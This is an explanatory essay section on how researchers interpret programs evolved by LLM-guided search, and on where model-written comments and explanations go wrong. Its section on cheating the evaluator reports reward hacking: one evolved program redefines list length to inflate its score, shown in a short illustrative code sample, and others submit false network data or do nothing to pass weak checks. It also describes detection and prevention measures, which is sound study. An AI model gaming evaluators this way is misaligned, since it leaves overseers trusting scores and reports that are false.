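Evolution can leave code that improves a program's score only on the tests used during the search. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 results from the competitive-programming tasks on private test cases that the search had not used. In nine of them, the program's private rating fell even though its public score rose.

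Software can do part of the cleaning. *DiSciPLE* (2025), a system that evolves programs to analyse scientific images and data, removes any code that the returned result doesn't depend on. It then drops calculated features that a regression gives little weight, and repeats the first step. The first step alone would not remove the useless branch above, because that branch changes the returned score.

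#### Deletion tests on AlphaEvolve's code

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, ran deletion tests on programs that AlphaEvolve had evolved for games with hidden information, such as poker. One of these programs, SHOR-PSRO, builds up a pool of strategies and repeatedly updates how it mixes them by blending two methods. The first gives more weight to strategies that a player would have gained from using more, and the second favours the strategies that currently score best.

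The researchers measured how much players could still gain by switching strategies, where a smaller gain is better. A positive number in the table means the changed program did better than the full one.

| Change | Games used in evolution | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first method | −2.292 | −1.268 |
| Remove the second method | −0.069 | +0.020 |
| Keep the settings fixed over time | −0.104 | +0.016 |
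| Remove momentum (the use of earlier payoffs) | −0.018 | −0.016 |
| Remove the rescaling of payoffs | +0.012 | −0.017 |
| Use a much shorter version without any of the last four | −0.038 | +0.059 |

The first method is essential. The second method and the changing settings helped on the games used in evolution, but on new games the program did slightly better without them.

The last three rows show why deleting one part at a time can mislead. On new games, momentum and rescaling each seem worth keeping, but the shorter version does better without either. Their value may have depended on other parts of the program. The shorter version also handles negative totals differently, so its advantage may not come only from the parts it leaves out.

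*Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization* (2022) describes a way to handle such interactions. The best evolved version of one program for graphics chips contained 1,394 edits. The researchers first discarded every edit that contributed less than 1% to the speed, then set aside those that helped on their own. The remaining 12 edits depended on one another and were few enough to test in all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations.

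### Comments written by the same model

Comments look like a shortcut past all this testing, because they give a reason for each line. The edit to the triangle program shows how little such reasons can be worth. These are the four constants it changed, with the model's comments:

| Constant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 35, "increased restarts to escape local minima" | 25, "balanced restarts and run length" |
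| Steps per run | 250,000, "longer runs for better convergence" | 280,000, "more steps for deeper exploration" |
| Starting temperature | 0.15, "higher initial temperature for more exploration" | 0.12, "initial temperature" |
| Cooling rate | 0.99992, "slightly slower cooling" | 0.99993, "slightly slower cooling (compensate more steps)" |

The program is a random search that accepts fewer bad moves as its "temperature" falls. A reader would find a sensible justification for 35 restarts in one version and for 25 in the next.

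If the program multiplies the temperature by the cooling rate at every step, as such programs usually do, the old settings scale it by a total factor of $0.99992^{250{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$ and the new ones by $0.99993^{280{,}000} \approx 3 \times 10^{-9}$. This confirms the comment that the new rate compensates for the extra steps, so two of the four changes largely cancel out.

Comments can also credit the wrong part of the program. In its description of SHOR-PSRO, the model wrote that blending the two methods may speed up the discovery of good strategies. Li and colleagues also credit the blend when they discuss the program's success on a new, larger version of Liar's Dice, but in their deletion tests the blend did not help on new games on average.

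Another program from the same study, VAD-CFR, averages a player's strategy over many rounds. Let $m$ be the largest regret in a round, meaning the most that a different action would have gained. For $m$ up to 2, round $t$ gets the weight

$$t^{\,2+0.75m} \times \frac{1}{1+m^{1.5}} \times \sqrt{1+\frac{m}{2}}$$

According to a comment in the code, the last factor makes rounds with high regret count for more. These rounds do count for more, but almost entirely because of the first factor. In round 1,000, raising $m$ from 0 to 1 increases the first factor 178-fold and the last by only 22%, while the middle factor falls by half. The researchers' shorter version of the program uses the weight $t^2$ and does better on new games.

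A language model writes the comment along with the code, before the code has been run, so the comment can at most record what the code was meant to do. The evaluator usually ignores comments, so a false one doesn't lower the program's score. Later edits can also change a line without updating its comment.

Comments may still help the model write code. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) reports that giving models correct comments from another source raised their success rate by 17.2% on average, while similar-looking comments about a wrong solution made no difference. But across 88 models, neither the number of comments nor their content correlated with how often the code was correct.

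Brown, He and colleagues (2025), in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, found that a program's description can seem convincing even when it is meaningless. They mainly used OpenEvolve to look for bijections, rules that pair the members of two collections one to one. In a side experiment, they gave it a formula and asked for a family of mathematical objects that the formula counts. They could check the counts automatically, but not whether the objects were interesting. Many programs had long docstrings, the descriptions at the top of a function, with elaborate definitions that seemed promising. When the researchers tried to construct an example, they found that the definitions were "ill-defined or nonsensical".

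In the main experiments, some of the models' responses attached the name of a known bijection to the wrong map. The researchers had a second language model judge, among other things, whether the code did what its docstring described. They found its scores unreliable because repeated judgements of the same program ranged from worst to best.

A docstring can be useful to someone who checks it. In one problem, the input is a path of north and east steps that ends on the diagonal and touches it only after a multiple of four steps. The task is to convert it reversibly into a path of the same length that never goes below the diagonal. OpenEvolve found the known solution, with a docstring of more than 600 words that includes a sketch of how to reverse the conversion.

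The program cuts the path at its first return to the diagonal. Let X be the first piece without its first and last steps, mirrored if the piece ran below the diagonal, and let R be the rest of the path after conversion. With 1 for north and 0 for east, the output is 1X0R if the first piece ran above the diagonal and 1R0X if it ran below. To reverse the conversion, one has to know which of these two forms the output has.

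The docstring proposes reversing both parts and testing which result is valid. Measuring the length of the part between the first 1 and the 0 that brings the path back to the diagonal is much simpler and settles the question, because the length of R is always a multiple of four and the length of X is always two less than a multiple of four. The docstring mentions the multiple of four, but only as one of the conditions to test.

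## How researchers make sense of evolved programs

An AlphaEvolve run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Nobody reads them all, so the value of readable code depends partly on which programs people open and what they look at instead of the rest. The best evidence comes from *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, in which Google DeepMind researchers followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months.

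### What the mathematicians looked at

The participants were faculty members and senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe. Some rarely wrote code, and others were proficient in Python. After a 45-minute introduction, they worked on problems they chose themselves and could ask AlphaEvolve's developers for help in a shared channel. The study team interviewed them after three or four weeks and analysed their messages and experiment logs.

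The mathematicians used a web interface with a chat assistant that turned their description of a problem into a starting program and an evaluator, often with code to draw each construction. During a run, a dashboard showed the best score over time, a family tree of the programs and a sortable table. For any selected program, it also showed the construction, pictures of it and a short summary written by a language model.

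Participants checked a new run several times on the first day, mainly to confirm it was working, and then about once a day or less. They often got the quickest clue from the score chart, where a larger jump suggested a new strategy and a tiny improvement could be luck or rounding error. Apart from the chart, they relied most on the constructions and the pictures. The summaries were vague but helped them decide which programs to investigate. The researchers conclude that reading a program of more than 1,000 lines is not an efficient way to judge progress.

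Ellenberg and colleagues also found the edge pattern in the isosceles triangle problem by looking at pictures, and Tao found the bell curves in the Kakeya problem the same way. Code became more important once researchers had a promising result and wanted the idea behind it. One paper from the study describes the hypercube construction, where shortening the code revealed the rule.

A score chart can be misleading even when the evaluator works correctly. One participant was looking for a small number of hyperplanes (higher-dimensional planes) that together slice every edge of a shape. The search made little progress because partial solutions earned no credit. The participant asked about partial credit, but warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A developer suggested a large penalty for missed edges, so that the search would still prioritize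 full solutions. Even then, the score could keep rising without the search getting any closer to a full solution.

One participant let a run continue to see "whether simpler ones might emerge", but the study doesn't report whether they did. There is some reason to look for simpler programs earlier in a run, because programs for mathematical tasks tended to get longer in the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded. Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) saw something similar in *MadEvolve*, where they evolved programs for cosmology. In one run, a program from generation 52 had 9 adjustable parameters and scored 0.971, where 1 is perfect. Programs from later generations had up to 64 parameters, but the best score was only 0.973. Someone who sorted the programs by score could easily overlook the simpler one.

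The study is good evidence of what its 11 participants paid attention to, but weak evidence of what worked best. The researchers come from the company that makes AlphaEvolve. They had no comparison group, and they didn't count how often participants opened the code or test what participants learned from it. The participants also had no strict limits on computing, so they could let a run continue or start again. The researchers acknowledge that they have little evidence of how well the summaries and other aids worked.

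### Programs that cheat the evaluator

A program can also raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, which researchers call reward hacking. This was common in the study. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

Another participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. This takes very little code, as a made-up version shows:

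```python
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1_000_000
```

Suppose a program returns three valid points in a list for which `len()` returns 1,000,000. An evaluator that uses `len(points)` as the score would give the program 1,000,000. If the evaluator also loops over the points to check that they obey the rules, it visits only the three real ones and finds nothing wrong. Counting the points inside that loop would give the correct score of 3.

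A programmer who read the file would probably notice these lines. The study doesn't report how the participant found the real case. In the made-up case, the absurd score would make people suspicious before they read the code. But if the class added one to the true length, the result would look like an ordinary new record, and someone would have to read the code or count the points to catch the error.

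Other tricks are easier to catch by checking the output. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 runs of three program search systems. One task was to schedule 300 transactions efficiently. The winning program scheduled only three, but the evaluator accepted the result. It scored about five times as high as the best program that the same model had written independently, without evolution.

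In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick, so a reader who looked only at the top programs might have thought the strategy was sound. Oved and colleagues caught it by rerunning the programs and counting the scheduled transactions. When they credited only programs that scheduled all 300, evolution's advantage on this task shrank to between 2% and 4%.

Rerunning a program did not expose another trick. The task was to plan how to send data across a network at low cost, and the evaluator calculated the cost from network data that the program submitted. A program could therefore deliver all the data and still get a falsely low cost, and a second run gave the same result. The researchers caught this only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. Someone reading the code would have needed to know that the evaluator did not check the submitted data, and a person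 who knew that could have fixed the evaluator.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a similar gap. The programs had to choose which entries to keep in a language model's limited working memory, but the evaluator didn't check how many they kept. Evolution found a program that passed by doing nothing (a "no-op"). The researchers added the missing check and ran the programs again. When a later program cheated in a different way, they discarded it and reported an earlier one.

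Sometimes the code is legitimate but the score measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues, the developers of MadEvolve, wanted programs that reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe. They first scored each program by its average accuracy across all scales. Evolution produced programs that were slightly better at small scales and much worse at the large ones that matter most for the science. Someone reading the code could not have spotted this problem without knowing which scales mattered. The researchers fixed it by penalising poor accuracy at large scales.

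#### Preventing and detecting cheats

Developers can also make cheating harder by limiting what the model may change. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that cheating was more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only limited edits. FunSearch's priority functions give the model few ways to cheat, because they only return numbers and the skeleton builds the set.

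*Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for programs that train a language model as quickly as possible to a required level of accuracy. Some of the evolved programs changed the loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors. The evaluator now replaces this formula with its own and keeps the training and test data fixed.

AlphaEvolve's interface includes an AI reviewer that checks each new experiment for known weaknesses before the search begins. Participants found it helpful, but new cheats still appeared during runs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) added a check during the search. After a program passes the evaluator, a second AI agent reads its code and decides whether it really solves the problem. Programs that the agent rejects can't become parents of new ones.

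Ishibashi and colleagues also found that more capable models cheated more often, which makes such checks more important as models improve. An agent that reads code should be able to spot a redefined length. It is less likely to detect false network data unless it has information about the real network. It could also easily miss the cosmology problem, because those programs did what the score rewarded.

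### Tools that help people follow a run

In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make evolved programs easier to understand while a search is running. They first watched eight engineers and graduate students explore 50 programs in the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program search system. One participant complained that there was a lot of information but none of it helped. Two said the most helpful part was the model's short description of each edit, which the interface made easy to miss. One of the researchers, an experienced competitive programmer, had been pasting code into ChatGPT and asking for the main idea.

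EvoMaestro collects each program's code and score, and the model's description of the edit and its reasoning. It displays the programs as a tree that grows outward from the centre, and marks any program that scores at least 15% better than its parent. A language model summarises the strategies tried so far, and a chat assistant explains individual programs with notes on specific lines. Users can suggest the next edit, merge two programs, or prevent further descendants of a program.

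EvoMaestro also groups programs with similar strategies. By default, it compares the model's descriptions of its edits, not the code. This could mislead users, because a model's description doesn't always match what its code does, as with the docstrings in the previous section. Users can choose to compare the code instead.

The same competitive programmer used EvoMaestro on a network routing problem for about 16 hours over seven days, without writing any code. He noticed that the best program ran for at most 20 seconds, although the limit was 50, and told the model to have it keep searching until just before the limit. This raised the score from about 44,000 to 44,500. After more guidance and more automatic evolution, the best score reached 45,800. The researchers did not run the search without him for comparison, so it's hard to say how much his guidance helped.

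#### How users rated EvoMaestro

Twelve people then compared EvoMaestro with ShinkaEvolve's interface, spending 25 minutes with each on different problems. They had to pick the most promising programs, describe the main strategies and find programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. Afterwards, they rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the median ratings.

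| Statement, in short | ShinkaEvolve | EvoMaestro |
|---|---|---|
| I can see which algorithm each program uses | 5 | 6 |
| I can compare programs effectively | 5 | 6 |
| I can easily find programs with unusual performance | 5 | 7 |
| The information is clearly organised | 5 | 7 |
| The information helps me complete my tasks | 5 | 7 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The statement that the chat assistant's explanations helped people understand difficult programs also had a median of 7, and the highest average of any statement. The median score for mental workload fell from 4.25 to 3.08 on a seven-point scale. But participants' median rating of how well they had done the tasks was the same for both interfaces.

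Liang and colleagues conclude that EvoMaestro improved people's understanding, but their evidence is participants' self-reports. The paper doesn't report whether participants described the strategies correctly or found the programs that cheated, although they were asked to do both. A fluent explanation can make people feel that they understand a program even when the explanation is wrong. The researchers warn that the machine-written explanations may be "plausible yet incorrect", and that experts may miss the errors. Each test also started with only about 50 programs, far fewer than an AlphaEvolve run can produce.

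### Whether machine-written explanations are correct

MadEvolve's automatic reports provide better evidence, because the researchers published excerpts with an expert's comments. To produce a report, the software traces the best program back through its ancestors. It then gives a language model the code of the original and final programs, their scores and some scientific background. The model identifies the main changes and suggests a physical reason for each. The report combines this analysis with a comparison of the two programs.

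Li and colleagues say the reports greatly sped up their understanding. They didn't measure this, but the comments show which parts of the explanations proved correct.

In the first reconstruction task, evolution raised the score from 0.752 to 0.924. The expert considered most of the changes described in the report reasonable. One of them combined several versions of the reconstructed map, giving each a different weight at different scales. The expert said no earlier reconstruction method had done this.

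The reason in the report for another change was poor. The change let the program smooth the data by different amounts in different directions. The model's explanation was that this corrected for redshift-space distortions, which appear in real surveys because the motion of galaxies makes them seem nearer or farther away than they are, but the simulated data had none. After tuning, the amounts of smoothing were almost equal in all directions, and removing the directional feature made no significant difference.

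The model had described the code correctly but given a reason that didn't apply to this data. A reader who didn't know how the researchers had made the simulations could easily have believed it. In a second task, recovering information lost to radio interference, the model gave the same mistaken reason for a different feature. The constant that controlled that feature was 1.055, where 1 would have meant no directional effect.

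In another run, the researchers started from a stronger reconstruction method, and evolution raised its score from 0.933 to 0.959. The report describes steps such as "phase nudging" and "guided anisotropic diffusion". The expert found the combination of ideas hard to interpret in detail.

But that report also included a clear, checkable claim that the program leaves the largest-scale features exactly as the original method reconstructed them. The measured results confirmed this, so a reader could have correctly predicted from it where the two methods would agree. On a finer grid, however, the evolved program did worse than the original at small scales, and the summary printed in the paper doesn't mention this risk.

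The model that writes these reports is given the code and the scores, but not the results of removing a part or running the program on different data. Herrmann and Pallez needed such experiments to understand c14. Running deletion tests automatically and including the results in the prompt might prevent some mistakes. The model's mistaken reason for the directional smoothing came mainly from a lack of background knowledge. The expert recognised the mistake from knowing how the simulations worked, and Li and colleagues say it would have helped to tell the model that the simulations had no preferred direction.

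#### A formula that ignores deadlines

In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) used ChatGPT to explain evolved formulas for scheduling jobs on factory machines. These formulas are shorter than most AlphaEvolve programs, but their nested operations can be hard to follow. ChatGPT receives the formulas and the meaning of each symbol, then describes in plain language what the formulas do. It also writes new formulas as the starting point for further evolution.

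Xu and colleagues planned to assess whether the explanations were clear, useful and faithful to the formulas, but they report no results from such an assessment. They showed that starting from ChatGPT's formulas led to significantly better schedules in three of six single-goal tests, which is evidence that ChatGPT can write useful formulas but not that it explains existing ones correctly.

One of the published explanations is wrong. ChatGPT presented one formula as an example of scheduling by deadlines and wrote that it uses "slack and transport times", where slack is the spare time a job has before its deadline.

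In ordinary notation and slightly simplified, the formula is

$$m\,\Big(\min\big(\max(N,\, P'+T),\, m\big) + W + T\Big)\,\max\big(\min(\max(Q,\,T),\,W),\,P\big), \qquad m = \max(T, P)$$

Here $T$ is the transport time, $P$ and $P'$ are the processing times of the current and next operations, and $N$ is the number of operations the job has left. $Q$ and $W$ are the length and workload of the queue. The original formula contains neither `SLACK` nor `rDD`, the symbol for the time left until the deadline. Changing a job's deadline therefore doesn't change its score, though a reader who trusted the explanation would expect it to.

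In this case, anyone with the list of symbols can find the mistake by looking for `SLACK`. A mistake like this would be much harder to find in a 1,000-line program, where people need the explanation most. Explanations are easier to trust when they lead to a precise claim that someone can test without following the code, such as Deep Think's formula for the size of the Kakeya sets.

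## Whether readable code amounts to an explanation

ChatGPT's claim that EvoSpeak's formula used deadlines was easy to refute. The formula has no variable for deadlines, so they cannot affect any job's score. If the scheduling rule had been a neural network that took deadlines as an input, people could only have changed some deadlines and checked whether the scores changed. Even if a thousand such tests showed no effect, a deadline could still affect the score of the next job.

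### What people can do with a program

Reading code can therefore sometimes establish a fact about all possible inputs. FunSearch's cap set skeleton is another example. It adds a vector only if the larger set still satisfies the rule, so every set it builds is a cap set, whatever the priority function does. The packing skeleton never overfills a bin, because it passes the evolved function only bins with room for the item. But a reader can't tell from either argument how large the cap set will be or how many bins the packing will use.

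People can also experiment on code by running one function on inputs of their choice, changing a number, or deleting a branch. Researchers can do much of this with a neural network too, but a program's named parts make it easier to decide what to change.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should design interpretable models from the start for decisions in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare. Developers in these areas often train an opaque model and then add a separate method to explain it, which she thinks is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. One advantage of an interpretable model is that people can follow the program that makes the decisions, so they don't have to rely on a separate explanation, which can be wrong about the model, as ChatGPT's was about the formula.

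This argument supports evolved code only when the code is simple enough to follow. Engineers who rely on a language model's summary of a 1,000-line program are again trusting an explanation separate from the program, even though they have access to the code.

### Which kinds of transparency code offers

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Zachary Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Simulatability* applies to the entire model, *decomposability* to its individual parts, and *algorithmic transparency* to the algorithm that trained it.

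According to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), a model is simulatable if a person can take an input and reproduce the output in a reasonable time and with a reasonable margin of error. A model made of simple parts can still be too large to simulate. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a model with so many simple rules that nobody could work out its decision in their head. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. It also treats simulatability as a goal of symbolic regression, a relative of program search that looks for short formulas.

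Whether a person can simulate code by hand depends on how much it computes, and the number of lines is a poor guide to that. With FunSearch's thirty-line function for eight dimensions, a person might work out one vector's priority in a minute. But finding the cap set requires the priorities of all 6,561 vectors, which would take 109 hours at that rate, and the person would then have to carry out the greedy procedure. The packing rule c14 has only four lines, and a person can use it by hand to choose among three bins once, but not to pack a sequence of 50,000 items.

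A much longer program can still be decomposable if each part has a clear job and affects the others only in limited ways. Evolved code often doesn't meet this condition. In c14, a bin's score depends on its neighbour in the list. In SHOR-PSRO, researchers removed two parts that had each seemed useful, along with others, and found that the two were unnecessary. A program with 20 parts has 190 pairs that might interact and more than a million combinations of parts to keep or delete. A reader can't tell which combinations matter by reading each part separately.

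Researchers use "algorithmic transparency" in different ways. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* apply it to the procedure that turns an input into an output. Anyone with the source code can inspect that procedure, so almost any program is transparent in this sense.

Lipton's notion of algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm, which for an evolved program is the search. People understand the cycle of prompting, scoring and storing programs, but the edits come from an opaque language model. Nobody could have predicted which of FunSearch's runs would find the 512-point set. The search's opacity matters less if people understand the final program, since they can then judge it without knowing how the search found it.

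### Rice's theorem

There is also a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from code by a general method. In the early 1950s, Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem applies to "returns 0 for every input" but not to "has fewer than 20 lines", which concerns only the program's text.

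To see why, suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program returns 0 for every input. They could use it to find out whether any program `q` ever stops when it runs on an input `y`, by checking this function:

```python
def wrapped(x):
    q(y)        # this may run forever
    return 0
```

`wrapped` returns 0 for every `x` if `q` stops on `y`, and never returns if `q` runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Similar constructions work for every other non-trivial property.

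The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones, as in the argument about the cap set skeleton. It doesn't apply if there are finitely many inputs and a time limit, because a computer could in principle try every case.

FunSearch's programs have a time limit, but testing them on every possible input is still infeasible. The uniform packing data has 81 possible item sizes, so there are $81^{120}$, or about $10^{229}$, sequences of 120 items. A guarantee for all of them has to come from an argument about the code, and no general method can be relied on to find such an argument.

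### The Collatz loop

Even very short programs can resist such arguments:

```python
def collatz(n):
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
    return n
```

The program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. It repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 5, it goes through 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop stops for every positive whole number.

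The number of steps is hard to guess from the code. The program takes 10 steps for 26 and 18 for 28, but 111 for 27, during which the value peaks at 9,232.

The full Collatz conjecture is still open, according to ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on new mathematics. The site also hosts a Lean-checked result from September 2026, credited to Lech Mazur, that a positive fraction of numbers $n$ reach 1 within $10.46 \ln n$ steps. The number 27 is not one of them, because it takes more than the 34 steps this bound allows.

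The Collatz loop is an extreme case. Most loops that programmers write stop for an obvious reason, partly because the programmer usually had a reason in mind. An evolved program only has to pass the evaluator's tests, so it may work even if no one, including the people who ran the search, has an argument for why it should.

### Why a rule suits its inputs

Some of what people want to know about a heuristic isn't in its code at all. If $h$ is a packing rule and $D$ is the distribution of item sequences, the average number of bins it uses is

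$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\text{bins}(h, x)]$$

The code specifies $h$ but not $D$. If many items were small enough to fill the gaps that c12 avoids, c12 would make the same decisions, but the reason for them would no longer hold. Someone who had the code but not the item sizes could work out every decision, but not whether it was a good one.

### A certain proof that people don't yet understand

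A recent mathematical proof shows that reading a proof can be very different from understanding it, even when the result is certain. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model.

Alpöge released only Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. According to Jay's *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, only one of the roughly 175,000 files had comments. Alpöge said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure is 60,000.

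In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof the next day. They confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step. They also looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

#### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything the final theorem didn't use. Jay reports that this would have removed only about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewritten proof with about 76,000 lines, a reduction of more than 99%. Most of the original lines had been in use, but the proof was far more roundabout than necessary. An evolved program could be roundabout in the same way, and a deletion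 test can find a useless branch but not a simpler way to do the whole job.

The developers recommend reading their "readable" edition instead of the compact version. It has more documentation and a clearer structure, but is roughly four times as long, at about 300,000 lines.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to independent checks of the original and compact versions, all of which passed. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI systems. The guide's 22 November version has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code already proves the theorem, so only the guide is incomplete.

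People have at least worked out the outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps. The proof first establishes a difficult bound on certain sums over primes. It then uses the bound to show that the zeta function, which is connected with the primes, has no zeros in a certain region. Finally, it uses a symmetry to show that the remaining zeros lie on a single line. The last two steps are well understood, but most of the difficulty is in the first, so someone who knows the three steps is still far from understanding why the proof works.

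#### What mathematicians want from a proof

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people have traditionally been able to grasp and share proofs. In principle, a mathematician can check such a proof without trusting anyone else.

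In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), written before the Riemann proof, Thomas Hales says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". By that standard, a Lean proof is extremely valuable even if nobody understands it. This view is compatible with wanting a better explanation, because people can rely on a theorem while they look for one.

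Mathematicians may not have to look long for a simpler proof. In October, OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical exception to the expected behaviour of primes, do not exist. Within weeks, mathematicians were publishing simpler versions, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the argument to three pages with the help of AI. He says it became shorter because he was trying to use more elementary methods. Another mathematician, Bryce Kerr, asks AI to explain the main idea of such proofs and then tries to fill in the details himself.

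A written explanation can also fail to match what the computer checked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Someone who studied only the written proof would be like a programmer who trusted a mistaken comment.

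People can safely use a theorem without understanding its Lean proof, just as they can rely on a checked cap set, but an evolved heuristic such as a packing rule comes with no such guarantee.

### Four tests of understanding

Whether somebody understands a program is something researchers can test. A participant could study the code for a fixed time, along with a description of the data, and then answer questions without running the code or asking a language model. They should be able to predict what the program will do, predict how well it will perform, repair a failure, and apply the idea to a new case. For c12, the questions might look like this:

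| Task | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an output | An item of 70 arrives, and the two open bins have 80 and 90 left. Where does it go? | In a new bin, because the gaps would be 10 and 20 |
| Predict performance | Will c12 usually beat best fit on 60 items from the uniform data? | No, because too few items arrive to fill the extra bins it opens |
| Repair a failure | Every item has size 67, and c12 puts each in its own bin. What should change? | It should accept a gap of 16, but only on data like this |
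| Apply the idea elsewhere | Bins hold 900, and sizes are spread evenly from 120 to 600. Which gaps should a rule avoid? | Those between about 40 and 120 |

The ability to predict outputs is the easiest sign of understanding to test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* used multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output. It also included questions about how a formula would behave as one variable changed within a range, which test whether people understand that variable's role. Researchers should record how long people take as well as how often they are right, as Kim and colleagues did in their pilot study.

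Questions about performance should cover cases without published results, because a participant could otherwise answer by remembering that c12 beats best fit on the standard benchmarks. The question about 60 items is harder to answer that way.

A repair should work without causing new problems. Raising c12's score for gaps of 16 to 18 from 0.98 to 1 is enough for items of size 67, but on the original data the same change would make c12 leave gaps that no item can fill. A reader who knew why c12 avoids those gaps would expect this, but might miss it if they only looked for the line responsible for the failure.

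Applying the idea to a different problem is the best test of whether a person can do without the code. The numbers in the last question are six times those in the original problem, and c12 would not adapt to them. It would accept a gap of 60, although no item is smaller than 120. A participant who had only memorised the thresholds of 7 and 21 would make the same mistake.

The experiment would also need a comparison group that saw many of c12's decisions but not its code. People can learn to predict a system by watching it, so a high score from those who read the code would show that reading had helped only if it exceeded the comparison group's score.

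## Readable code as a reason to deploy evolved heuristics

Companies that run evolved code benefit when people can understand it, because somebody has to maintain it and fix it when it fails. Google cites readability as one reason for using an evolved heuristic in its data centers. The heuristic is short enough for readers to check how easy it is to understand.

### The Borg heuristic

Google's scheduler, Borg, decides which machine runs each job. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if it has free processor cores. Suppose a machine has 64 cores and 256 GB of memory, and Borg gives it four jobs that each need 8 cores and 64 GB. The jobs fill the memory and leave 32 cores idle. Engineers call unused capacity like this stranded resources.

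Novikov and colleagues treat the problem as online bin packing in which every item has two sizes. For each machine that could take a new job, the evolved function receives four numbers: the cores and memory that the job needs, and the cores and memory that the machine has free. Let $x$ be the share of the free cores that the job would take and $y$ the share of the free memory. The function returns

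$$\text{score} = -\left(x + y + \frac{y}{x} + \frac{x}{y}\right)$$

and a higher score is better. The two fractions add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when $x = y$. They favour machines where the job would use up cores and memory at the same rate. The terms $x + y$ favour machines with more room. For a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB, the scores look like this:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | Score | Left after the job |
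|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| B | 16 | 16 GB | −5.50 | 12 cores, no memory |
| C | 16 | 32 GB | −3.25 | 12 cores, 16 GB |
| D | 40 | 160 GB | −2.20 | 36 cores, 144 GB |

Machine B ranks last because the job would strand 12 cores there. Machine C has eight more free cores than A but scores lower because those cores make it less balanced. Machine D ranks first because it is balanced and has the most room.

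The code calls the two shares `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, which normally would mean what is left over, but they measure what the job takes. An engineer who trusted the names would conclude that the function prefers nearly full machines, which is the opposite of what it does.

An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved the function from Borg's existing heuristic. A simulator scored each candidate on historical snapshots of Google's workloads and capacity, and the developers then tested the result on recent data that the search had not used. It beat the existing heuristic, so Google deployed it across all its data centers, where measurements agreed with the simulator. On average, the function recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025, it had been in production for over a year, according to the announcement by Novikov and colleagues.

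### Four advantages over a neural network

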